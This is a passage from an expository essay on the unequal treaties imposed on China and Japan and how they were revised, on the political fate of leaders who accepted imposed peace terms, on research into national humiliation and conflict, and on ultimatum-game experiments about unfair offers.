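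Punishments for the same offence could differ absurdly by nationality. In 1929 police in Shanghai's International Settlement, which foreigners governed, raided gambling dens and arrested some three hundred people. Wang describes the outcomes in *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties*. About 160 Chinese defendants received fines of $200 to $450 or 50 days in prison. The British court only told most of the British defendants to stay away from such places, and the Spanish court released the Spaniards because such gambling was apparently legal in Spain. Two Russians, whose government had given up its privileges in 1924, got 50 days and a fine from the Chinese court.

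The treaties also fixed tariffs. China could charge only about 5 percent on imports, while some Western duties were as high as 100 percent, as China's first minister to Britain noted in the 1870s. Most Chinese duties were sums of silver per unit of goods, so inflation reduced them further. If a duty starts at 5 percent and prices then rise by 60 percent, the effective rate falls to

$$\frac{5}{1.6}\approx 3.1\ \text{percent}$$

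China could not correct this without the consent of the treaty powers, the states that held these privileges.

Foreigners lived and traded mainly in designated treaty ports. According to *Michael Auslin. Negotiating with Imperialism* (Hoare, 2024), a review of the historian's work, Japan's terms were milder than China's. The table draws partly on that comparison.

| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
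| Import duties | About 5 percent from 1843; control regained around 1930 | Mostly 5 percent from 1866; full control regained in 1911 |
| Foreign courts | Until 1943 for Britain and the United States | Until 1899 |
| Customs service | Foreigners ran it | Japanese officials ran it |
| Foreign self-government in ports | Extensive, above all in Shanghai | Effectively over in Yokohama by 1867 |
| Foreign troops | Permanent garrisons in Beijing, 1900–1941 | Small garrisons in Yokohama into the 1870s |

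The foreign-run customs service made the terms in China easier to enforce. After 1911 it paid foreign creditors out of the revenue before the Chinese government received the rest. China therefore had few chances to default, whereas Germany could reopen the dispute over reparations every time a coal delivery was due.

### How a concession to one power spread to all

The treaties also had most-favoured-nation clauses, which entitled one foreign state to any privilege that China or Japan gave another. Such clauses can be mutual, but these were one-sided. Murase, in *The Most-Favored-Nation Treatment in Japan's Treaty Practice during the Period 1854–1905* (1976), describes them as a way to secure "equality in exploitation".

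A most-favoured-nation clause could turn a minor provision in another country's treaty into a serious problem. The United States and China agreed in 1844 that they could revise their treaty after twelve years. Britain's 1842 treaty had no such provision, but in 1854 Britain claimed the same right through its most-favoured-nation clause. China's refusal to revise the British treaty was one of the grievances behind the Second Opium War.

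The clauses made it very expensive to buy back a right from one country at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting one country's merchants into the interior would cost Japan 1, and that Japan would value the end of that country's courts at 5. A separate deal would leave Japan 4 better off. But if fourteen countries can claim the same access and only one gives up its courts, Japan's gain is

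$$5-14\times 1=-9$$

A country that let Japan raise duties on its goods would lose business to countries that did not. In 1878 the United States agreed to let Japan set its own tariffs, but only once the other powers had done the same. Britain refused, so the agreement never took effect.

Revision therefore required almost every government to agree. If each of fourteen governments had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the chance of unanimity would be $0.9^{14}$, or about 23 percent. In practice the governments watched one another closely, and especially Britain, which had the most trade to lose. Once Britain gave way, unanimity became much easier to get.

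### China from 1842 to 1943

After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842 required China to open five ports, cede Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars. A supplementary treaty the next year added extraterritoriality and a most-favoured-nation clause. The United States and France obtained similar treaties in 1844 without fighting.

Britain wanted more concessions and went to war again in 1856, with France as its ally. In the treaties signed at Tianjin in 1858, China agreed to open more ports, accept foreign envoys in Beijing and let foreigners travel inland. In 1859 Chinese forces stopped the British and French envoys on their way to exchange ratifications. The following year British and French troops took Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. Under the Beijing conventions, China confirmed the earlier terms, agreed to a larger indemnity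 and ceded Kowloon, opposite Hong Kong.

The largest payment came after the Boxer Uprising, when eight powers sent troops to relieve their besieged legations in Beijing. The Boxer Protocol of 1901 required China to pay 450 million taels of silver (a tael was a little over an ounce) over 39 years, plus interest. China also had to let foreign governments station troops in the capital.

Britain first promised to give up its courts in China in a commercial treaty of 1902. The promise had no date, and it applied only once the British government was satisfied with the state of Chinese law. The two sides met more than sixty times to negotiate the treaty, according to a Chinese official Wang quotes.

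Foreign powers first lost real privileges in China because of war and revolution abroad. China ended the privileges of Germany and Austria-Hungary when it declared war on them in 1917, and the Soviet Union gave up Russia's in 1924. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, the Allies declined to discuss the treaties and gave Germany's former rights in Shandong to Japan, a decision that set off the May Fourth protests.

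Pressure inside China had more effect. Crowds occupied the British concession at Hankou in January 1927, and Britain agreed to return it the next month. In July 1928, after the Nationalists had brought most of the country under one government, the United States recognized China's right to set its own tariffs. That agreement still required China to treat the United States the same as other countries, so China did not fully control its tariffs until Japan, the last important holdout, consented in May 1930.

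Extraterritoriality lasted longer. The Nationalist government declared that it would end on 1 January 1930, but the main powers kept their courts. British and Chinese negotiators had a draft agreement by June 1931. Japan invaded Manchuria that September, and China, which now needed Western support, stopped pressing the issue.

Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in treaties signed on 11 January 1943. Japan by then occupied most of the ports where the courts had sat, so they lost little by this. Two days before the treaties, Japan had agreed to do the same in a deal with the Chinese government it had installed in Nanjing. Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997.

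### Japan from 1858 to 1911

The United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France all signed commercial treaties with Japan in 1858. The shogunate, the military government that then ruled Japan, had seen in China what refusal might bring. (Samurai opposed to the treaties killed its chief minister, Ii Naosuke, in 1860.)

In *Negotiating With Imperialism*, Auslin (2000) rejects the view that the shogunate was passive. It won arguments over where the ports would be and when they would open. In 1862 it persuaded Britain to delay the opening of several ports and cities by five years. The Western powers also used force. Their ships bombarded the forts at Shimonoseki in 1864, and two years later Japan had to accept duties of 5 percent on most goods, well below many of the original rates.

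A new government took over in Japan in 1868 and made revising the treaties one of its main aims. The treaties allowed either side to request changes from 1872, though neither could end them on its own. Iwakura Tomomi, a senior minister, led a mission to the United States and Europe to prepare for revision. In Washington its members decided to try for a new treaty at once, found that they lacked the authority to sign one, and sent two colleagues back to Japan to get it. They also realized that the other powers would claim any concession they made to the Americans. The mission gave up on revision and studied Western institutions instead.

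Japan then tried to negotiate with all the powers together, and Kayaoglu notes that they presented a united front at a conference in Tokyo in 1882. By 1887 Foreign Minister Inoue Kaoru had the outline of a bargain. Foreigners would be allowed to live anywhere in Japan, and in return their governments would give up their courts in Japan, provided that foreign judges sat in Japanese courts.

Inoue's plan for foreign judges came at a bad time. In October 1886 the British ship *Normanton* sank off the Japanese coast. The British officers and crew escaped in lifeboats and all the Japanese passengers drowned, yet a British consular court cleared the crew of misconduct. After an outcry, another British court sent the captain to prison for three months. When Inoue's plan leaked, critics objected that it replaced one violation of sovereignty with another. Inoue suspended the talks and resigned.

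His successor, Ōkuma Shigenobu, approached the powers one at a time. In 1888 Japan signed an equal treaty with Mexico and let Mexicans into the interior. It offered the other powers the same access if they too accepted Japanese courts. The United States agreed that the most-favoured-nation clause entitled a power to a concession only if it met the same condition, but Britain did not. By 1889 Ōkuma had signed new treaties with three powers. But he too had agreed to some foreign judges, and a nationalist threw a bomb at him. Ōkuma lost a leg, and the government halted the talks.

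Britain signed the decisive treaty in London on 16 July 1894. It agreed to give up its courts in Japan without requiring foreign judges in Japanese courts, and British subjects gained the right to live and trade throughout the country. The treaty would not take effect for at least five years, which gave Japan time to finish its new legal codes. The other powers had followed by the end of 1897, and the foreign courts closed in 1899. The British treaty still limited some Japanese duties, but it expired twelve years after taking effect, so Japan recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911.

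### Why Japan succeeded first

*The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (Kayaoglu, 2007) compares Japan and China and attributes the end of Western courts there mainly to legal reform. Western governments gave up their courts once a country had built a state-run legal system. Kayaoglu finds that neither power nor culture explains the timing.

The 1894 treaty fits this account well, since its start date depended on Japan's new legal codes. Kayaoglu also gives good reasons to doubt that power explains everything. Belgium and Switzerland had extraterritorial rights in countries they could never have conquered, and the great powers imposed no such system on weak states in Latin America. Ideas about which peoples were "civilized" seem to have influenced who had to accept foreign courts.

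But legal reform was not always necessary. Turkey got rid of foreign courts at Lausanne in 1923, three years before it adopted its main Western-style codes, because it had just won a war. China had a modern civil code by 1931 but had to wait until 1943 to get rid of them. The foreign governments also judged for themselves whether a country had reformed enough, so their verdicts are hard to separate from their interests. Japan could reform its courts partly because it had an effective central government from about 1870, while China had a revolution in 1911 and then more than a decade of rival warlords. This makes it hard to tell, from these two countries alone, whether legal reform mattered or the political strength that made it possible.

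Japan's growing power is the obvious alternative explanation. Its victory over China in 1894–95 can't explain Britain's decision, because the fighting began nine days after the treaty was signed in London. But expectations about Japan's power may still have influenced Britain. Japan already had a modern army and navy, and Britain had reason to want a friendly state in East Asia that could limit Russian influence. Hymans, in the *Korean Journal of International Studies*, argues that Britain acted from genuine respect for legal propriety as well as material interest. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much Britain would have conceded for either reason alone.

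The evidence on rivalry among the powers is mixed. According to Hoare, Auslin credits Japanese negotiators with playing foreigners off against one another, whereas Kayaoglu finds that the great powers mostly worked together to preserve their courts. Both could be right, because the powers shared an interest in keeping their privileges but competed for trade. Rivalry helped Japan on details in the early years, and probably again after Ōkuma stopped negotiating with all the powers at once.

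Opposition at home delayed revision twice, but it also improved the result. In the late 1880s, public anger stopped Japan from accepting a treaty that provided for foreign judges. By 1893 opposition politicians were demanding that the government enforce the old treaties to the letter, which would have confined foreigners to the ports. Foreign merchants had become used to looser rules and wanted access to the whole country. Japan had never granted this access, so it had something valuable to offer. China had less to offer because it had let foreigners travel inland since 1858.

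### "Unequal treaty" as a political claim

Qing officials did not at first object much to foreign courts, which spared them the trouble of judging quarrels among foreign sailors. Two Chinese jurists whom Wang discusses, Liu Shishun and Zeng Youhao, traced such arrangements back to ancient Egypt, where Phoenician and Greek merchants could live under their own laws. They saw those early cases as a convenience that did not require giving up sovereignty.

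The same terms looked worse as Chinese readers learned how Western states treated one another. In 1864 the Qing government distributed 300 copies of a translated American textbook on international law. Officials could now compare the treaties China had signed with the principle that states were equal. The diplomat Zeng Jize concluded that weak nations used international law to protect themselves while strong ones often violated it.

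By the mid-1920s "unequal treaties" had become a slogan, and publishers brought out more than a dozen books with the phrase in the title. In a book on the subject, Wang argues that rival forces in China kept retelling the history of the treaties to support their claims to legitimacy. An earlier article, *The Discourse of Unequal Treaties in Modern China* (2003), traces how the phrase became a political symbol. A party had a strong claim to rule if it could present itself as the one to abolish the treaties, but risked looking like a collaborator if it accepted a partial revision.

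The slogan grouped together quite different treaties, including some that China had signed without a war. The grievance had some basis, since the gambling defendants of 1929 got different sentences for the same offence. But the slogan's use suggests that resentment of imposed terms can grow over time rather than fade, as people acquire new standards for judging the terms and politicians find new uses for them. The treaties are central to what Chinese leaders call the "century of humiliation", and Wang finds that they still make Chinese jurists wary of any weakening of national sovereignty.

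### Legal arguments for release

A state that wants to escape a treaty can argue that it signed under coercion, but for most of the period this argument had no legal force. Rasmussen (2025) explains in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* that lawyers once considered coerced peace treaties binding, including those with China. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui argued that if a defeated state's promises did not bind it, its enemy would have no reason to stop short of destroying it. Because of this version of the commitment problem, even the weaker side might want coerced promises to be binding.

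That view became hard to defend after governments renounced war as an instrument of policy in 1928. After Japan seized Manchuria, the League of Nations declared in 1932 that its members should not recognize treaties obtained by such means. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, now makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter.

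Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the basis for the convention, a coerced treaty covered by the rule is void in all its parts, and the victim doesn't lose its rights by going along with the treaty for years. The Commission wanted the victim to be completely free to decide its future relations with the state that had coerced it.

The rule has important limits, however:

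- It covers armed force only. Soviet-bloc and many developing countries wanted to include economic and political pressure, but most industrialized democracies opposed this, and the conference settled for a non-binding declaration.
- The force must be unlawful. A state acting in self-defence, or with the authorization of the UN Security Council, may still be able to impose terms.
- The force must have procured the treaty. It is not enough that fighting happened at about the same time.
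- The convention does not apply to treaties made before it took effect in 1980. The customary rule behind it is older, but it emerged only between the founding of the League and the Charter of 1945.

Because of the last limit, Article 52 does not make the treaties of 1842 or 1858 void from the start. Their validity depends on the law of their own time, which allowed coercion. Li adds that the convention deals with coercion in the making of a treaty and has no rule against unequal content, so a state that freely signs a very one-sided treaty can't escape it on that ground alone.

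In the 1920s China relied mainly on a different argument, the doctrine that a treaty lapses when the circumstances behind it have fundamentally changed (*rebus sic stantibus*). All Souls College's *Unshackled?* (2026) describes the main test of this argument. In November 1926 China ended its 1865 treaty with Belgium, under which only Belgium could request revisions. Belgium sued at the world court in The Hague. China's foreign minister, Wellington Koo, had to deny that the court had authority over China, although he had long argued for a court with binding authority over states.

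There was no procedure for applying the doctrine, and China could not expect the court or the League to take its side. The court never ruled, because the two governments went back to negotiating. In 1928 Belgium agreed to give up its courts in China, but only once most of the other powers had done so.

The doctrine survives in a narrow form as Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. It applies only to a change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, that removes an essential basis of their consent, and that radically alters their remaining obligations. A state cannot use it against a treaty that fixes a boundary. Governments have good reason to keep the doctrine narrow, because a state whose power has grown could otherwise claim that almost any old treaty no longer bound it.

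All Souls College contrasts China's failure to end foreign privileges through law with Turkey's success in ending them through war. The Ottoman government had announced the end of these privileges in September 1914, a step Japan never attempted, as Kayaoglu notes in *The Ottoman Empire's Elusive Dream of Sovereignty* (2010). The Allies would not accept it until Turkish forces had beaten the Greek army. China did regain control of its tariffs through peacetime negotiation, so force was not strictly the only method that worked, but the Chinese government had first reunited most of the country by force.

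### How long the terms and the peace lasted

The terms in China lasted much longer than the peace. Britain and China were at war again 14 years after Nanjing, and British troops returned to fight in 1900, 40 years after the Beijing conventions. In 1856 it was mainly Britain, the victor, that wanted to change the terms, which fits Maoz's finding that winners often start later disputes. Nanjing would count as a failure if measured only by the time to the next war, even though Britain kept nearly all the privileges it had won and added to them.

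Japan's record is in some ways the opposite of China's. After the bombardments of the 1860s, Japan fought no Western state until the foreign courts on its soil had closed. It ended the treaty terms without going to war against the countries that had imposed them.

Kayaoglu lists sixteen places where Britain once had extraterritorial courts. In eleven of them, including Korea, Egypt and Morocco, the courts closed because an imperial power had occupied the place or made it a protectorate. Only Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China ended them by negotiation, and Turkey had to fight first. These five had stayed independent long enough to bargain, so their experience probably makes peaceful revision of the treaties look easier than it was.

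The stronger side may gain more from a concession if it makes it while it still has something valuable to give up. Britain gave up its courts in Japan while they were still valuable, and the two countries became allies in 1902, less than three years after the courts closed. By the time Britain made its concession to China in 1943, it had very little left there to give up, and no comparable friendship followed. Other differences may also explain these outcomes, since Britain and Japan shared a rival in Russia, and China was about to return to civil war.

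## Humiliation and the fate of leaders who accept imposed terms

A victor that dictates terms needs a leader on the losing side to sign and carry them out, and that leader takes a large political risk. The leader signs because the alternative is invasion or ruin. Once the danger has passed, rivals can say that a braver leader would have refused, and nobody can prove them wrong because the invasion never happened. If enough people believe the rivals, the leader loses office, or worse. Successors who rose by attacking the terms have good reason to disown them, and the victor has lost the partner who would have kept them.

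### Leaders who took the blame

Matthias Erzberger, a German Catholic politician, signed the armistice of November 1918. The army's leaders had demanded an armistice six weeks earlier, and its commander, Paul von Hindenburg, advised Erzberger to sign even if he couldn't improve the terms. A year later Hindenburg told a parliamentary inquiry that Germans at home had stabbed the army in the back. People who spread this legend blamed civilians, especially socialists and Jews, for the army's defeat.

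Erzberger had also urged Germany to accept the Treaty of Versailles. A nationalist press campaign helped drive him from the finance ministry in March 1920, and two members of a right-wing terrorist group murdered him in August 1921. Hindenburg became president in 1925. But the men who signed the treaty itself fared better than Erzberger, and one of them, Hermann Müller, twice became chancellor.

In Japan, Ii Naosuke's enemies gained power by attacking the treaties with the Western powers, then kept those treaties. Ii had approved the American treaty of 1858 without the emperor's consent and had several of his critics executed. His enemies also hated him for imposing his own choice of the next shogun. After his murder in 1860, the shogunate's opponents rallied behind the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians", and they overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government could not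 expel the foreigners either, so it left the treaties in force and tried to renegotiate them.

Li Hongzhang had been reluctant to fight Japan, and in 1895 he negotiated the end of the war for China. A Japanese extremist shot him in the face during the talks. The treaty required China to cede Taiwan and pay 200 million taels of silver, and candidates for the imperial examinations petitioned the court to reject it. Many Chinese called Li a traitor, and he lost his post as governor of the region around the capital. The court carried out the treaty anyway and sent Li to sign the Boxer Protocol in 1901. Blaming him probably helped the dynasty, which lasted until 1912.

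Public anger at officials who accept such terms can also keep a government from signing a treaty. On 4 May 1919 about 3,000 students gathered in Beijing to protest against the Allies' decision on Shandong. They burned the house of Cao Rulin, a minister who had helped negotiate earlier concessions to Japan, and beat China's envoy to Tokyo. Strikes spread to other cities, and in June the government dismissed both men and a third official. China's delegates in Paris then refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles. Japan kept Shandong without China's consent, but agreed in 1922 to return it.

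### Leaders who survived

West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, faced much the same accusation as Erzberger. In November 1949 he accepted international control of the Ruhr's industry, and in return the Allies stopped dismantling many German factories. The leader of the Social Democrats called him the "Chancellor of the Allies". Yet Adenauer won the next two elections, and by 1960 the Social Democrats had accepted West Germany's membership of NATO.

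In 1951, Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, signed the peace treaty and, on the same day, a security treaty that let American forces stay. He lost office in 1954, but two of his protégés led the country from 1960 to 1972 and kept the alliance.

Neither Adenauer nor Yoshida had signed his country's surrender. German generals signed Germany's in 1945, and the Allies later hanged two of them. Foreign troops then occupied all of Germany, which made it much harder to claim that civilians had betrayed an undefeated army. Adenauer and Yoshida could also show that each agreement they signed gave something back, whereas Erzberger had only losses to show. Rapid economic growth also helped them, and the occupiers barred many of their nationalist rivals from politics for several years.

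A signatory can survive without most of these advantages. Adolphe Thiers had spoken against war with Prussia in July 1870. In 1871 he signed away Alsace and part of Lorraine and became president of France. Monarchists forced him out in 1873, but mainly because he had come to support a republic. Napoleon III, who had started the war, lost his throne and died in exile.

### How often losing leaders are punished

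The different fates of Thiers and Napoleon III fit a wider pattern. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) calls a leader "culpable" if they were in power when the war began, or took over during it and had political ties to a culpable predecessor. Croco found that the public punishes culpable leaders who lose a war but spares non-culpable leaders who lose. According to Croco's slides, *Understanding Leader Behavior*, the data cover 396 leaders of 291 warring states in 85 wars.

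By this measure, politicians who take over a losing war and end it should be fairly safe. The stab-in-the-back legend helped to remove that protection in Germany by making people culpable for losing the war instead of for starting it. (Erzberger was an imperfect case, since he had supported the war enthusiastically in 1914.)

A leader's colleagues may also be more dangerous than the public. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, argues that leaders who did not start a civil war are more likely to be punished by members of their own ruling coalition, because their willingness to negotiate divides the coalition. The argument concerns civil wars, but a cabinet deciding whether to accept a foreign ultimatum could split in the same way.

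A leader's fate after defeat also depends on the type of government. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which fall between the two. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also face exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. They therefore had little to gain by accepting a moderate defeat.

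Suppose a leader cares only about avoiding such punishment. Accepting moderate losses now gives a chance $s$ of staying safe. Fighting on gives a chance $w$ of a result good enough to be safe, and otherwise ends in disaster and punishment. The leader fights on if

$$w>s$$

In an example with invented numbers, a dictator with a 90 percent chance of surviving a moderate defeat would keep fighting only if the chance of recovery were above 90 percent. The leader of a mixed regime with a 10 percent chance of surviving the same defeat would keep fighting even if the chance of recovery were only 11 percent. Goemans found that wars with losing mixed regimes do last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

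This may add to the selection problem in comparing settlements. If leaders of mixed regimes refuse moderate terms, their wars should end more often in total defeat and dictated terms, and these regimes may also keep the peace better or worse than others afterwards.

Victors might get more concessions from a frightened leader by making it safer to lose office. Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more when the outcome affects their hold on power less and when losing power has milder consequences. A promise of safe exile could therefore make a deal possible without changing its terms.

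Leaders can also shift the blame to a subordinate. Using records of thousands of foreign ministers, Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that replacing a foreign minister shortens wars. They argue that the replacement lets a leader who started a losing war end it without taking the blame. This method has limits. In 1919, China's government satisfied protesters' immediate demand by dismissing officials, but it still could not sign the Treaty of Versailles.

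None of these studies isolates the effect of signing imposed terms. Leaders who sign have usually lost a war as well, and the public may be punishing them for the defeat.

### Aggression against weaker states

Resentment can also outlast the leaders who signed the terms. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart defines humiliation as an emotional response to what people see as an undeserved loss of status in the eyes of others (*The Consequences of Humiliation*, 2020, discussed by Rathbun, Larson and colleagues in *Roundtable XXIII-48*, 2022). Like anger, it involves a sense of injustice, but it also brings self-doubt. A humiliated state may therefore do nothing for years, until it feels strong enough to succeed.

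Barnhart used records of militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as wars, to compare states that had lost a dispute with states that had not. The defeated states were 42 percent more likely to start a new dispute in the next ten years. For example, if 20 of every 100 undefeated states started one, about 28 of every 100 defeated states would.

After twenty years, great powers were more likely to act against states that had no part in the original conflict, while minor powers more often sought revenge on the state that had beaten them. In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), Barnhart found a similar pattern in data on territorial changes from 1816 to 2000. Great powers that had lost territory against their will were more likely to try to seize territory later, especially from third parties, and rarely took direct revenge. Barnhart argues that they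 choose weaker targets because they have the most status to lose from a second failure.

France after 1871 is the main example. Instead of attacking Germany to recover Alsace-Lorraine, it took control of Tunisia in 1881. Bismarck encouraged this to distract France from the lost provinces. The next year Britain intervened alone in Egypt, where France had long had a special interest. French leaders, fearing that their country was sinking to the rank of Italy or Spain, decided to annex part of the Congo. Other European governments then hurried to claim African territory to avoid being left out.

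If this account is right, a humiliating peace may harm people who had nothing to do with it. Statistics on renewed conflict between victor and loser count the 43 years after the Treaty of Frankfurt as a success and leave out France's conquest of Tunisia. The 2026 study of extreme defeats also found that losers directed their later disputes at states other than the victor, which suggests that these statistics miss similar conflicts elsewhere. A victor that cares only about its own safety may not mind, but anyone who wants imposed terms to produce peace in general should count these conflicts against those terms.

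Barnhart also expects treaties that give a defeated power a lasting inferior status to be particularly humiliating. The Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, banned Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea. In 1870, while France was losing to Prussia and could not help enforce the treaty, Russia's foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, announced that Russia would no longer obey the ban. Humiliation may explain why Russia still cared about the ban after fourteen years, but the change in the balance of power better explains why it acted in 1870.

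### Experiments on humiliation and force

Defeat changes a country in many ways at once, so historical data can't easily isolate the effect of humiliation. Barnhart therefore ran survey experiments in which some Americans read about American military failures or about other states ignoring American rights. These readers were more willing to support aggressive policies than people who had read nothing. But the effect seemed to work more through anger than through humiliation, and the stories could also have changed what people believed about threats to their country.

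In *National Humiliation and International Conflict*, Masterson (2020) avoided the second problem by making people feel humiliated about something unrelated to foreign policy. He recruited 804 American adults online in 2018 and randomly assigned them to write about a time when they were humiliated, a time when they were ashamed, or their last trip to the grocery store. They then read about a country that had invaded a smaller neighbour, and said whether the United States should send troops to push the invader back. Masterson varied whether the description said that sending troops would be very costly and whether it mentioned American status.

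Humiliation increased support for sending troops, but shame did not. The increase appeared mainly when people were told that intervention would be very costly. In that condition, the essay raised support by 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1 through its effect on humiliation. The warning about cost lowered support by 0.079 in the sample as a whole, so humiliation offset almost all of that drop. Mentioning American status made no difference, which counts against the idea that humiliated people support war mainly to regain status.

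People risk nothing by supporting a hypothetical war, so Masterson also ran a laboratory experiment in which 196 participants could lose real money by choosing to attack. As before, humiliated participants attacked more because they were less sensitive to the cost.

*Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (Masterson, 2022) concludes that humiliation shrinks the bargaining range. This gives a reason why the loser's cost of war might fall, which Fearon's model leaves out. In the earlier worked example, such a fall put the dictated terms outside the range but left the moderate ones inside it.

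The experimental conditions differ from those after a real treaty, though. Masterson's participants had just written about a private humiliation, while a government reconsidering a settlement after twenty years is dealing with a national one that many of its citizens never experienced. The essays also provoked anger and fear, so isolating the effect of humiliation requires a statistical assumption that nobody can fully test.

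The victor's rhetoric may matter as well as the terms. In a survey experiment reported in *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2024) found that aggressive rhetoric from a foreign leader increased the approval a president could expect from going to war and reduced the value of a compromise. A victor who boasts about a settlement could therefore make it harder for the other side's leader to defend.

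### Teaching the "century of humiliation"

Chinese accounts usually date the century of humiliation from the First Opium War, which began in 1839, to the Communist victory in 1949. The end date reflects politics as well as law. The Nationalist government got Britain and the United States to give up their courts in China, but ending the century in 1949 gives the Communist Party the credit.

Masterson, citing the political scientist Zheng Wang, notes in the *Roundtable* that the slogan "never forget national humiliation" became popular only in 1915, more than seventy years after the Opium War. That year, Japan presented China with its Twenty-One Demands, and the Chinese government accepted most of them under an ultimatum.

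In the early 1990s, almost fifty years after the foreign courts closed, the Communist Party launched a Patriotic Education Campaign. Schools, museums and the news media taught that foreign powers had humiliated a once great country. Under Mao, official history had given more weight to class struggle and revolutionary victory. Many scholars think the Party changed its emphasis because it needed a new source of legitimacy after it crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989.

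Masterson compared political groups in China and India through the twentieth century and found that they spread stories of national humiliation when they could blame the humiliation on their opponents without being blamed themselves, or when they wanted the public to make sacrifices. Crises of legitimacy and traumatic events did not explain these campaigns very well. The stories caught on when the authorities did not suppress them, when the groups had many links to their audience, and when that audience was not struggling to survive.

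Stories of national humiliation still seem to affect what people want. Masterson (2024), in *Catching Fire*, studied more than 1.6 billion Chinese social media posts. After users posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to post about it too, and about using military force and maintaining territorial claims. Some of this pattern could come from users and followers reading the same news, and censors influence which posts survive. Posts are also an uncertain guide to government decisions.

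### Do leaders manufacture the grievance?

The Chinese case gives some support to a rival explanation, in which leaders who already want to change the terms talk about humiliation to justify themselves. Humiliation would then result from revisionism rather than cause it. Joseph Parent makes this objection to Barnhart's book in the *Roundtable*. He points out that politicians have dishonest as well as honest reasons to call something humiliating, since the word justifies extreme responses. He also observes that the European empires behaved very similarly in the late nineteenth century, although only one had lost the Franco-Prussian War.

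Barnhart replies that governments may also seek status to avoid future humiliation, which could explain why Italy joined the scramble for Africa. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because a state that has not been humiliated can still count as acting from fear of humiliation.

Kathleen Powers, another reviewer, sees better evidence in the finding that states are more likely to start conflicts after losing to a weaker opponent. Frustrated ambitions could explain why losers in general fight again, but humiliation more easily explains why they would be more likely to do so after losing to a weaker state. Powell's model offers a simpler explanation that doesn't involve emotion. A strong state that loses to a weak one ends up with less than its strength could win, and the model predicts a risk of conflict in that situation. The model less easily explains why great powers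 would turn on third parties.

In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) are similarly careful about cases where threats seem to have strengthened a target's resolve. They think concern for honour and reputation can have this effect, but they also consider whether something else caused both the threat and the resolve.

Masterson's experiments are the strongest evidence that humiliation can affect decisions, not just serve as an excuse for them. He chose at random which participants to humiliate, so their earlier views on war cannot explain the difference between the two groups. The experiments can't show how often humiliation has affected decisions in history.

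Leaders can exploit a grievance that they also feel. Masterson argues that audiences can tell when a speaker is faking, so parties that campaign on humiliation tend to choose leaders who sincerely feel it, and even cynical leaders may come to feel it themselves. A government could start such a campaign for tactical reasons and find twenty years later that its officials and voters will not accept a compromise.

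The rival view is probably right about timing. Politicians have a good deal of control over which humiliations people remember and when, and the generals' version of 1918 shows that they can use a false story to do it. But they need an audience ready to believe them, and harsh terms that stay in force for years keep reminding people of the grievance.

Negotiated terms can provoke the same accusations of betrayal. In September 1905 Japan signed a treaty with Russia at Portsmouth that gave it control of southern Manchuria's main railway. Crowds in Tokyo rioted because Japan's delegates had not obtained an indemnity, and police killed more than a dozen people. The Japanese government had let the public expect far more than its exhausted army could win.

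## Experiments on unfair offers and their extension to states

The crowds in Tokyo objected to a peace that was probably better for Japan than another year of war. Economists see a simpler version of this behaviour in the laboratory, where people often turn down money because they think an offer is unfair.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. They divide it that way if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. The players usually don't know each other and meet only once, so a responder can't refuse in the hope of a better offer next time.

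If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any amount above zero, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer the smallest amount possible. A victor in Fearon's bargaining model reasons similarly when it demands nearly everything the loser would give up to avoid a war.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982, and their 21 pairs of players behaved differently. The average offer was 37 percent of the money, and seven proposers offered half, according to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

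Many researchers have repeated the experiment since. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combines 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the money and responders refused 16 percent of offers. That refusal rate understates how much people object to unfair offers, because most proposers avoid making them. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent and refuse most offers below 20 percent.

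Even a selfish proposer should therefore be fairly generous. If only one responder in five would accept a tenth of the money, a proposer who offers that much keeps 18 percent on average, while one who offers 45 percent and is almost always accepted keeps nearly 55 percent. Responders don't seem to learn to accept low offers with experience. In one experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, people played 100 rounds with changing partners and quickly converged on offering and demanding equal shares.

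Societies differ widely in what they consider a fair offer. Joseph Henrich found that Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon offered an average of only 26 percent and that responders refused just one of 21 offers. Henrich and colleagues then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people often refused even offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. The differences were related to how people traded and cooperated in everyday life. A victor therefore can't assume that terms it considers generous will seem generous to the loser.

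### What makes people refuse

Most of these experiments involved small sums, and people might be less willing to reject unfair offers when more money is at stake. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this in Indonesia with sums of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. As the sums rose, responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers hardly changed their offers.

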